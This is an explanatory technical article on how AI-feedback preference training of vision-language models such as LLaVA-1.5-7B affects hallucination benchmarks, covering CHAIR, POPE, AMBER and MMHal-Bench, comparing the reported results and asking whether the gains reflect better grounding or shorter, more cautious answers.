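# Do hallucination benchmark gains after AI-feedback training show that vision-language models see better?

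## How vision-language models are trained on AI feedback and how hallucination is scored

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. It usually consists of an image encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model that writes the answer, and a network that connects the two. Most of the direct evidence about AI feedback and hallucination concerns LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 that joins a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder to a language model of about 7 billion parameters. Anyone can download it and retrain it within hours on one well-equipped machine, but it is small and weak compared with the leading systems of 2026.

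Hallucination is content in a model's answer that the image does not support. A model shown a kitchen may mention a refrigerator that isn't there because kitchens usually have one. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found that guessing from what is usually present explains much of this error. In its tests on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, about half of the objects that models hallucinated belonged to the ten most common kinds. Such guesses can also be true, since most kitchens do have a refrigerator. Grounding is the degree to which an answer depends on what the image shows and is correct about it, which makes it a stricter standard than accuracy.

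Since 2023, researchers have tried to reduce hallucination by training models on preferences between answers. At first people supplied these preferences, but increasingly another AI model does, which is called AI feedback. Papers on this training report large falls in hallucination, and the question is how much of each fall comes from better grounding.

### Preference pairs and DPO

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same input $x$ (an image and a prompt), where each pair has a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then trains the language model to earn high rewards. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen et al., 2023) brought this method to vision-language models, using 10,000 human comparisons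 that cost about 3,000 dollars.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, needs neither the separate reward model nor the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which each answer has a hidden reward $r$ and the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference in rewards:

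$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The usual training goal is to raise the average reward while paying a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference is normally the base model, that is, the model as it was before the feedback training. This goal has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving that for the reward gives

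$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The rescaling constant, $Z(x)$, is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it cheaply. But it is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that depends only on the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the reference. Write $h(y)$ for the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the probability of an answer $y$. Then

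$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the expression in brackets becomes $0.1 \times 2\log 2$, about 0.139, and the loss drops to 0.626. Each update raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

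The image enters this formula only as part of $x$, which is the same for both answers. The model can lower the loss by learning any feature that separates preferred from rejected answers, whether or not it relates to the image. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) writes the difference between two answers as $Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$, where $Y_p$ is the behavior people really prefer, $Y_s is a shallow bias that correlates with it in the data, such as more frequent use of certain words, and $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. Training is meant to teach the preferred behavior, but the model learns whichever difference is easiest to learn. Their remedy was to have people correct only the false passages in an answer, so that the two answers in a pair were otherwise the same.

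### RLAIF-V, step by step

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a fully open method for training vision-language models on preferences from a model, called the labeler, instead of from people. In one version, LLaVA-1.5-7B learned from the preferences of LLaVA-NeXT, a 34-billion-parameter model. In the other, the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM was its own labeler.

Suppose a photograph shows a woman at a kitchen table with a bowl and a cup on it. A cat sleeps on a chair beside her, and behind them are an oven and a sink. There is no fork and no refrigerator. RLAIF-V begins by drawing several answers to the same prompt from the model in training, with the same settings and different random seeds. Two of them might be:

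- Caption A: "A woman sits at a table with a bowl, a cup and a fork. A cat sleeps on a chair beside her, and a refrigerator stands by the wall."
- Caption B: "A woman sits at a table with a bowl and a cup. A cat sleeps on a chair beside her, and there is a refrigerator next to the oven."

Both responses come from the same model under the same conditions, so they are similar in style and their remaining differences are more likely to be in content. Yu, Zhang and colleagues call this the deconfounded strategy.

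Next, a language model (a small Llama 3, which they trained for the job) splits each answer into separate factual claims, leaves out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes/no question. Caption A yields questions such as "Is there a fork on the table?" and "Does a refrigerator stand by the wall?" The labeler looks at the image and gives each question a probability of "yes" and a probability of "no". Where "no" is the more probable, the claim counts as rejected. The score of the whole answer is minus the number of rejected claims:

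$$S(y) = -\,n_{\text{rej}}$$

If the labeler judges every claim correctly, caption A scores −2 and caption B scores −1, so B becomes the preferred answer. The procedure is appealing because an open model can answer a yes/no question about one small fact much more easily than it can judge a paragraph. Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the pairs produced by this claim-by-claim method, compared with 66.7% when the labeler rated each answer as a whole. Evaluators counted as agreeing if they found the preferred answer better than the rejected one or equally good.

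Counting rejected claims favors answers that make fewer claims. "A woman sits at a table" contains nothing false, so it scores 0 and beats both captions. Yu and colleagues also tried using the share of claims rejected instead, but human agreement was lower, at 83.3%. They kept the count and added a filter that drops pairs whose preferred answer is too short, until preferred and rejected answers differ by less than one word on average. Answers of similar length can still differ in how many claims they make, since a remark about the cozy atmosphere adds words without adding anything for the labeler to reject.

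The method keeps at most two of the surviving pairs per prompt and trains the model on them with DPO, at $\beta = 0.1$. The newly trained model then answers a new batch of 4,000 prompts, the labeler scores the answers, and training resumes, for four rounds in all. Each round uses new answers because a fixed set of pairs would reflect the mistakes of an earlier version of the model. For the 7B model, data collection took 48 hours and training took 6 hours on a machine with eight A100 processors. Object hallucination on the Object HalBench benchmark fell by 80.7% relative to the base model.

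The trained model can also choose among its own answers. It generates, say, 32 and keeps the one with the highest DPO reward per token. Results labeled "best-of-N" include this selection, so they don't measure the effect of training alone.

### Counting false objects in captions: CHAIR and Object HalBench

The oldest of the common measures is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. A program reads a caption, picks out the words that name any of COCO's 80 object kinds, maps synonyms onto them ("player" becomes "person") and checks each against a list of what the photograph contains. The list combines COCO's object labels with the objects that people mentioned in their own captions of the photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both, because with either source alone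 the program marked more objects as false that were really there. Two rates follow:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{false objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one false object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In 2018, CHAIRs measured the share of sentences that contained a hallucinated object, since captions were one sentence long. Vision-language models write paragraphs, and CHAIRs now measures the share of whole captions that contain one. This makes the score sensitive to length, because a single hallucinated object makes the whole caption count as hallucinated.

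Neither rate registers what a caption leaves out. For that, researchers add coverage, also called object recall:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{true objects mentioned}}{\text{objects in the image}}$$

*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) includes it to make sure that reducing hallucination has not led to missing content. The kitchen photograph contains eight COCO objects: person, table, bowl, cup, cat, chair, oven and sink. The results for captions A and B, and for a third, very short caption, are as follows.

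| Caption | Objects named | False | CHAIRi | Any false object? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 (fork, refrigerator) | 25% | yes | 75% |
| B | 8 | 1 (refrigerator) | 12.5% | yes | 87.5% |
| C: "A woman sits at a table." | 2 | 0 | 0% | no | 25% |

Caption B has half the CHAIRi of caption A and higher coverage, but the same CHAIRs, because both captions contain a false object. Caption C has no false objects, so both of its CHAIR rates are better than B's, but its coverage is much lower. Across all three captions, CHAIRs is 67% and CHAIRi is 17% (three false objects out of eighteen).

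CHAIR scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8% and its captions grew from 64 words to 91. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the prompts and length limits match. CHAIR is still in regular use; *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

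Object HalBench, in the form that most feedback-training papers use, is CHAIR with a different method of extracting objects. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues took 300 COCO photographs and eight prompts that request a detailed description, and had ChatGPT extract the objects from each response instead of matching words against a list. They found ChatGPT more accurate and more complete. The benchmark's mention-level rate corresponds to CHAIRi. Its response-level rate resembles CHAIRs, but the denominator includes only responses that name at least one of COCO's 80 kinds of object, so a response that describes only mood and lighting is not counted.

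### Yes/no questions: POPE

POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, avoids captions altogether. Li and colleagues designed it because caption scores shifted so much with the prompt. They drew 500 COCO photographs, each with more than three labeled objects, and wrote six questions for each of the form "Is there a cat in the image?" Three of the six name objects that are present and three name objects that are absent. This is object probing, and the difficulty lies in how one chooses the absent objects. POPE has three versions:

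- Random: any absent objects. For the kitchen, perhaps a surfboard, a train and a giraffe.
- Popular: the three most frequent objects in the dataset that this photograph lacks, perhaps a car, a bottle and a handbag. The same few names return in image after image.
- Adversarial: the three absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones that are present, perhaps a refrigerator, a knife and a microwave.

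Each version has 3,000 questions. Researchers later extended the benchmark to images from two other datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA, bringing the total to 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). The benchmark is still in use, with the same three versions, in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026).

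Scoring follows the standard treatment of two-way classification, with "yes" as the positive answer. Let TP be the number of correct "yes" answers, FP the number of "yes" answers about absent objects, and FN the number of "no" answers about present objects. Then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

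Suppose that on the adversarial version a model answers "yes" for the cat, the bowl, the chair and the refrigerator, and "no" for the knife and the microwave. Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/3, F1 is 86%, and accuracy is 5/6. The yes-rate, the share of all questions answered "yes", is 4/6. It should be one half, and Li and colleagues report it alongside the other scores because some early models were far from that. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in every version. MultiModal-GPT, another early model, answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial versions and still had an F1 of 66.7, because its precision was one half and its recall was one.

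Researchers disagree about how well a model's yes/no answers reflect its free descriptions. Li and colleagues found the two consistent. The model InstructBLIP answered "no" when asked about 1,303 objects, and none of those objects appeared in its captions. Sun and colleagues found yes/no results that disagreed with the same model's detailed descriptions, so they built a benchmark of open questions instead.

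### AMBER

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has both a yes/no part and a captioning part. It uses 1,004 photographs that models were unlikely to have seen with labels in training. Annotators listed everything visible in each photograph, including background such as floor and carpet. The annotations cover 337 kinds of object, compared with 80 in COCO.

For the captioning part, the model receives the prompt "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns from the caption, keeps those on the list of 337, and computes CHAIR and coverage much as above. It also computes Hal, the share of captions that contain any false object, and Cog, the share of mentioned objects that annotators had marked in advance as tempting but absent, like the refrigerator in the kitchen. AMBER computes CHAIR for each caption and then averages the results, so short captions count as much as long ones. On captions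 A, B and C, this gives 12.5%, whereas pooling all mentions gave 17%.

The yes/no part of AMBER has 14,216 questions. Of these, 4,924 are about existence, and the right answer is always "no" because every question names an absent object. Another 7,628 are about attributes, which can be a state ("Is the cat black in this image?"), a number ("Are there two chairs in this image?") or an action. The last 1,664 are about relations, which here means only whether two objects touch. RLAIF-V's published AMBER results use only the yes/no part.

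AMBER calculates precision and recall with "no" as the positive answer, whereas POPE uses "yes". The six answers about the kitchen have an F1 of 86% under POPE's convention but 80% under AMBER's, because precision is now 2/2 and recall 2/3. The reversal matters more when the questions are unbalanced. The accuracy, precision and recall that Wang and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5-7B can all be correct only if "no" is the right answer to about two-thirds of the questions. That proportion can be used to calculate the scores of a model that ignores the image and always gives the same answer.

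| Constant answer | POPE accuracy | POPE F1 | AMBER accuracy | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50 | 67 | about 34 | 0 |
| Always "no" | 50 | 0 | about 66 | about 80 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B has an AMBER accuracy of 72.0 and an F1 of 74.7. A model that always answered "no" would have a higher F1. Wang and colleagues saw the risk of rewarding refusal and kept accuracy over all questions as a check. On that measure, LLaVA-1.5-7B beats always answering "no", but only by about six points.

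### Open questions with a judge: MMHal-Bench

Object lists cannot be used to score an answer to "Where was this photo taken?" MMHal-Bench, which Sun and colleagues introduced with their training method, uses a judge model to score such answers. It has 96 questions, each about a different photograph from the OpenImages collection. The questions span twelve topics, with twelve questions for each of eight types: attributes, objects that are not there, comparison, counting, spatial relations, environment, whole-image description, and a remainder that includes reading text. Sun and colleagues chose questions on which an early 13-billion-parameter LLaVA had hallucinated, so the set is deliberately difficult, especially for models related to it.

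For the kitchen photograph, an absent-object question might be "What color is the dog under the table?" The human-written reference answer would be that there is no dog. The judge, GPT-4, receives the question, the reference answer, the names of the objects in the image and the model's response. It does not receive the image, because the version of GPT-4 available to Sun and colleagues accepted only text. If the response is "The dog is brown", the judge should mark a hallucination. The benchmark reports the average rating and the share of responses with hallucinations.

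GPT-4 agreed with human judgments in 94% of cases in a check on two models' responses. In *RLHF-V*, however, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on this benchmark because the object names and reference answer leave out too much of the picture. They used human raters to measure the hallucination rate instead. Sun and colleagues themselves warn that short or evasive answers can score well, and recommend pairing the benchmark with one that measures helpfulness.

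### Other ways to a better score

Better grounding should improve all of these scores, but other factors could improve some of them too. The trained model may name fewer objects, which gives it fewer chances to be wrong. It may answer "no" more often. The judge may be related to the labeler, so that training teaches the model to match the judge's biases. The model may have become more reliable only on a narrow vocabulary, such as COCO's 80 object names. The difference may also be due to chance, since some of the benchmarks are small.

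## What the training papers report, and where their benchmarks disagree

After RLAIF-V training, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored better on every automatic benchmark Yu and colleagues used, but by very different amounts. The share of image descriptions with a hallucinated object fell by four-fifths, while accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions rose by about three points. If training had simply made the model see better, both measures should have improved clearly.

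| Model | Object HalBench: answers with a false object (%) | MMHal-Bench: answers with a hallucination (%) | AMBER yes/no accuracy | AMBER yes/no F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5 | 63.5 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| The same after RLAIF-V | 10.5 | 32.3 | 76.8 | 84.5 |
| OmniLMM-12B | 19.4 | 36.5 | 86.5 | 89.5 |
| The same after RLAIF-V | 4.5 | 32.3 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, labeler for the 7B model | 12.6 | 34.4 | 81.4 | 85.4 |
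| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 28.1 | 83.4 | 87.4 |

Yu and colleagues call the reduction consistent across benchmarks, which is true of its direction. Human raters also found a fall of about a third for the 7B model. On Object HalBench, the trained 7B model has a lower hallucination rate than its own labeler. But the labeler is still more accurate on AMBER and scores far higher on MMStar (51.6 against 35.4), a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions chosen because they require the image. The small model is better at keeping false objects from COCO's list of 80 out of its descriptions, but it would be strange to conclude from this that it now sees better than the large model that supplied its preferences.

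The two AMBER scores together also show where the 7B model's three points came from. Let $A$ be the accuracy and $N$ the share of all questions that the model correctly answers "no". AMBER treats "no" as the positive answer, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2N}{2N + (1-A)} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N = \frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

By this calculation, the base model correctly answered "no" on 46% of the questions and "yes" on 27%. After training, correct "no" answers rose 17 points to 63%, and correct "yes" answers fell 14 points to 14%. Since "yes" is the right answer to about a third of AMBER's questions, the model went from confirming roughly four-fifths of the true statements to roughly two-fifths. The 12B model changed much less, gaining 2.4 points in correct "no" answers and losing 0.9 in correct "yes" answers. These calculations assume that Yu and colleagues used AMBER's standard scoring.

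### Ranking the same models on two benchmarks

The RLAIF-V table has eight models trained on some kind of feedback. LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V learned from human preferences, Silkie from GPT-4V's, and the two RLAIF-V models from those of open labeler models. The other three, HA-DPO, POVID and AMP-MEG, learned from preference pairs that their makers built by rule, such as by inserting errors into a correct answer. If Object HalBench and AMBER measured the same thing, they should rank these models in roughly the same order.

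Spearman's rank correlation measures this. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. With $n$ models and a rank difference $d$ for each,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

| Model | Object HalBench (rank) | AMBER accuracy (rank) | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V 12B | 4.5 (1) | 88.0 (1) | 0 |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 10.5 (2) | 76.8 (6) | 16 |
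| RLHF-V | 12.2 (3) | 72.6 (8) | 25 |
| Silkie | 27.1 (4) | 82.2 (3) | 1 |
| AMP-MEG | 31.7 (5) | 79.5 (5) | 0 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 38.1 (6) | 79.7 (4) | 4 |
| HA-DPO | 39.9 (7) | 75.2 (7) | 0 |
| POVID | 48.1 (8) | 82.9 (2) | 36 |

The squares sum to 82, so $\rho = 1 - 492/504 = 0.02$. A model's rank on one benchmark is almost useless for predicting its rank on the other.

That number is less damning than it looks, because the eight models started from different places. OmniLMM-12B had an AMBER accuracy of 86.5 before any RLAIF-V training, higher than seven of the eight trained models. A ranking of final scores is partly a ranking of base models. The fairer comparison is each model's gain over its own base, which the table allows for five of the eight:

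| Model | Base model | Fall on Object HalBench (points) | Rise in AMBER accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V 7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.0 | 3.3 |
| RLAIF-V 12B | OmniLMM-12B | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| HA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.6 | 1.7 |
| Silkie | Qwen-VL-Chat | 13.3 | 0.3 |
| POVID | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.4 | 9.4 |

The correlation between the two columns of gains is −0.1, but it rises to 0.8 without POVID. Both values stay the same if gains are measured as a proportion of each base model's errors. So nearly all the disagreement comes from POVID, which barely improved its descriptions but had by far the largest gain on yes/no questions.

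Other papers give POVID quite different scores. *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists its AMBER accuracy as 71.9, eleven points below the figure in the RLAIF-V table. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) also lists 71.9, only 0.2 points above the base model's 71.7. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) lists 78.4 for POVID and 78.8 for its base model. By contrast, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) lists a gain in AMBER F1 from 74.7 to 86.5. If Zhang and colleagues' 0.2-point gain is right, the correlation across the five models becomes 0.9.

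The AMBER accuracy reported for the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B also varies across these papers, from 71.7 to 78.8, a spread about twice as wide as the gain from RLAIF-V training. Its Object HalBench scores vary less, from 51 to 56%. For the RLAIF-V 7B model, the papers report Object HalBench scores from 8.6 to 20.8%, but all of them show a very large fall from the base model.

### The same checkpoints under one protocol

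Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, removed most of these differences. They tested the released versions of four models trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B, all with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. They added their own model to the comparison after each of its two training stages. The first stage, OPA, trains the model on reference answers and on its own answers as corrected by GPT-4V. The second stage, OPA-DPO, adds preference training.

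| Model | Object HalBench (%) | AMBER captions with a false object (%) | MMHal-Bench rating (0 to 6) | POPE adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.7 | 34.7 | 2.01 | 84.9 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 58.0 | 46.6 | 1.88 | 80.0 |
| HA-DPO | 54.0 | 35.6 | 1.89 | 84.9 |
| POVID | 50.7 | 34.3 | 2.08 | 84.8 |
| OPA | 28.0 | 23.2 | 2.41 | 82.5 |
| RLAIF-V | 16.0 | 16.2 | 3.00 | 81.6 |
| OPA-DPO | 13.0 | 11.6 | 2.83 | 82.6 |

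The benchmarks that score free text rank the six trained models almost identically, but POPE, which asks yes/no questions, does not match them. Object HalBench and the captioning part of AMBER put the models in the same order, although they use different photographs and object lists. MMHal-Bench, which relies on a judge, gives the same order except that the top two are swapped. POPE's correlation with Object HalBench across the six models is 0.03, and none of the six beats the untrained base on POPE.

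POPE asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects, so one can calculate the number of each kind of error from accuracy and precision. On the 1,500 questions about present objects, the base model wrongly answered "no" about 306 times and the RLAIF-V model about 500 times. On the 1,500 about absent objects, wrong "yes" answers fell from about 146 to 53. The same shift toward "no" raised accuracy on AMBER, where most right answers are "no", but lowered it on POPE. Yang and colleagues also saw fewer "yes" answers from their own model, which they describe as slightly conservative, avoiding claims it is unsure of.

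A conservative shift is not inevitable. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B using 8,386 preference pairs from HSA-DPO, an earlier project that graded hallucinations by severity. One version used standard DPO, and another used the original HSA-DPO loss, which weights rejected answers by severity. For the other two, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini first checked every pair, and the team kept a pair if either model approved it. LLaVA then rewrote the preferred answers that had failed, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the rewrites. The "zero-shot" version gave the checkers only instructions and left 8,062 pairs. The "two-shot" version added two worked examples, which made the first check stricter, leaving 7,874 pairs.

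| Model | Object HalBench CHAIRs | Object HalBench CHAIRi | AMBER captions with a false object (%) | POPE adversarial precision | POPE recall | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.00 | 15.72 | 35.9 | 89.92 | 79.13 | 84.18 |
| Standard DPO | 37.67 | 11.98 | 25.2 | 90.63 | 78.07 | 83.88 |
| HSA-DPO | 38.00 | 11.74 | 25.1 | 90.70 | 78.07 | 83.91 |
| Checked pairs, zero-shot | 36.00 | 10.41 | 25.5 | 90.25 | 78.33 | 83.87 |
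| Checked pairs, two-shot | 40.33 | 12.81 | 26.9 | – | – | – |

The two-shot model has no valid POPE recall or F1. Every version hallucinates less than the base in its descriptions, and every version with a valid F1 scores slightly below the base on POPE. With standard DPO, the model missed about 16 more objects that were present than the base did and wrongly accepted about 12 fewer that were absent, a net loss of four correct answers out of 3,000. That difference is small, so yes/no performance is more safely described as unchanged, while captions improved by about 15 points. The captions also covered a little less of the image.

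The elaborate checking seems to have bought little. Besides changing the pairs, the two checked versions used a modified loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta - \lambda \bar S)\big)\Big], \qquad \beta = 0.1,\ \lambda = 0.5$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$ from the DPO loss and $\bar S$ is the severity of the rejected answer, scaled from 0 to 1. The idea is to demand a wider gap when the error is worse. But with these settings the severity term shifts the quantity inside $\sigma$ by at most 0.05, which at the start of training strengthens an update by only 2.5%. So the modified loss is very close to standard DPO, and the similar scores are what one would expect. Alqahtani and colleagues are open about the study's limits: it used one base model, did not repeat training with different random seeds, and had no people check the labels or the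 results.

### Newer models

LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinates so much in its descriptions that almost any sensible training helps. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, trained it and four newer models with a method called ViPSy. The model describes a photograph eight times, an image generator makes an image from each description, and a large judge model (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) lists what these images have in common with the photograph. The model then writes eight more descriptions with that list as a hint. The judge picks the best and worst grounded of these eight as a pair for DPO. The model is not given the hint during DPO or afterwards.

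| Model | Object HalBench (%) | AMBER captions with a false object (%) | HallusionBench accuracy | CV-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.3 → 4.0 | 36.8 → 9.6 | 46.8 → 48.1 | 61.9 → 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.0 → 7.6 | 26.4 → 23.3 | 57.7 → 60.4 | 78.3 → 78.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.3 → 7.3 | 24.6 → 17.3 | 64.2 → 65.4 | 81.6 → 81.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 11.6 → 9.6 | 8.3 → 7.8 | 50.8 → 54.6 | 55.0 → 56.8 |
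| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.6 → 5.0 | 38.8 → 29.4 | 56.0 → 57.7 | 75.8 → 76.4 |

HallusionBench has yes/no questions about images such as charts, maps and optical illusions. CV-Bench tests spatial relations, counting, depth and distance. On the newer models, the Object HalBench gains are only one or two points, which would be a handful of its 300 descriptions. The HallusionBench gains are at least about as large for the newer models as for LLaVA. Training can therefore improve both captions and yes/no answers, at least with this method, and there is no sign here that a model merely learned to say "no".

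The two captioning benchmarks no longer agree. Before training, Kimi-VL has the best Object HalBench score of the four newer models and the worst AMBER score, while mPLUG-Owl3 has the worst Object HalBench score and the best AMBER score. Differences in caption length probably explain much of this disagreement. On AMBER, 8.3% of mPLUG-Owl3's captions contain a false object, and the average share of false objects per caption is 5.4%. This means that in captions with any error, about 65% of the named objects are false, which can happen only if those captions name very few objects. The same calculation for Kimi-VL gives 15%, or about one false object in seven. Comparing rates across captions of such different lengths is therefore weak evidence of what either model sees.

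*SAVAA* (2026) reports a similar case within AMBER, between two models that the study had not trained with feedback. Qwen3-VL-8B answers 89.1% of the yes/no questions correctly and LLaVA-NeXT-7B answers 85.3%. Yet 59% of Qwen3-VL-8B's captions mention a false object, compared with 49% of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's. Qwen3-VL-8B mentions more of what is there (coverage of 74% against 64%), and a slightly smaller share of the objects it mentions are false. By most standards it describes the photographs better, and its worse score comes from a measure that penalizes long captions.

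Zhang and colleagues trained another newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on human preferences from RLHF-V instead of AI feedback. Standard DPO cut its hallucination rate from 43.2% to 30.6% on Object HalBench and from 44.4% to 22.6% on AMBER captions. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with hallucinations rose slightly, from 49% to 52%. Their variant of DPO, which puts more weight on words that the model fails to connect with the image, improved results on all three benchmarks.

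On AMBER's yes/no questions, they report that standard DPO lowered accuracy from 90.0 to 86.2 and raised F1 from 86.0 to 88.9. They attribute such results to caution, since the model says "yes" less often and so rejects more statements, both false and true. But the two base scores cannot both be correct, because AMBER computes F1 on "no" answers. "No" is the right answer to about 66% of the questions, so a model that gets only 10% of all questions wrong must correctly answer "no" to at least 56%, which puts its F1 at about 92 or higher. If the base model's accuracy and F1 were swapped in the table, its scores would be possible. Accuracy would then have gone from 86.0 to 86.2 and F1 from 90.0 to 88.9, leaving no loss of accuracy to explain.

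### Different skills, or bad measurement?

The benchmarks may disagree because they measure different skills. Writing a description is a different task from answering a question about one named object, and most of the preference data consists of longer answers. MMHal-Bench differs from both. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) points out that its answers can also contain errors in relations, numbers and inferences from context. If so, a model may well improve at one task but not another, and there is no reason to expect the scores to rise together.

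The paper on self-injected hallucinations has the most direct evidence for this. Its method, APASI, takes the model's own descriptions and replaces about a fifth of the sentences with invented ones about objects that often appear in such scenes. The original description is the preferred answer. In the largest version, trained on 130,000 pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench rate fell from 51.0 to 23.2%, while its POPE F1 fell from 85.9 to 85.0. When the POPE prompt was changed to make the model describe the image before answering, the base model's F1 rose to 86.9 and the trained model's to 87.4. So the trained model's better descriptions did help with yes/no questions when it wrote them first. Its advantage was only half a point, though, much smaller than the 28-point fall in its Object HalBench rate.

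This explanation fits RLAIF-V less well. Its training prompts included questions about images from several question-answering datasets as well as requests for descriptions, yet its POPE score fell much further than APASI's.

The other reading, that some of the benchmarks measure hallucination badly, also has plenty of support. Different papers report different AMBER results for POVID. Answering "no" often or writing short captions can improve a score. Scores on general benchmarks can mislead too. In Nam and Jeong's tests, the RLAIF-V 7B model scored 42.4 on CV-Bench, against 61.9 for its base model. The drop looks like serious damage to the model's vision, but the test setup could account for part of it. LLaVA-RLHF 13B scored 20.5 on MMStar in the same tests and 34.2 in those of Yu and colleagues. A gap that large for one model suggests that part of it comes from the test setup, perhaps from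 how the chosen option is read off.

Both readings are right about part of the evidence. The near-zero correlation in the RLAIF-V table is mostly a result of bad measurement, since it depends on mixing base models and on one disputed score. The split between free-text and yes/no results is better supported, because it appears both when one team tests all the models in the same way and in Alqahtani and colleagues' independent training runs. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, feedback training reliably reduces false objects in descriptions but usually doesn't improve the model's ability to tell whether a named object is present.

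That still doesn't show how the descriptions improved. Better use of the image, a general reluctance to name objects and shorter captions can all produce the same fall in CHAIRs. A coverage score helps a little, but it is averaged over hundreds of photographs, so new correct details in some can hide omissions in others. Alqahtani and colleagues say that separating removed hallucinations from omitted facts would require comparing the models' outputs image by image, and they did not keep all of the outputs needed.

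## Audits of yes/no object questions

POPE scores stayed flat or fell after most of the feedback training described so far. Whether this means that the trained models see no better depends on how reliable POPE is. Since 2025, researchers have found problems in its answer key and in how scripts read the models' answers that can move a score by several points.

### Errors in the answer key

POPE takes its answers from COCO's object annotations. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people rechecked all 500 photographs and agreed on whether each object was present, absent or ambiguous. The three versions of POPE share 1,500 "yes" questions and differ only in their "no" questions.

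| POPE's answer | Version | Object present (%) | Object absent (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | all three | 76.9 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| No | random | 0.3 | 98.4 | 1.3 |
| No | popular | 2.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 |
| No | adversarial | 2.2 | 90.5 | 7.3 |
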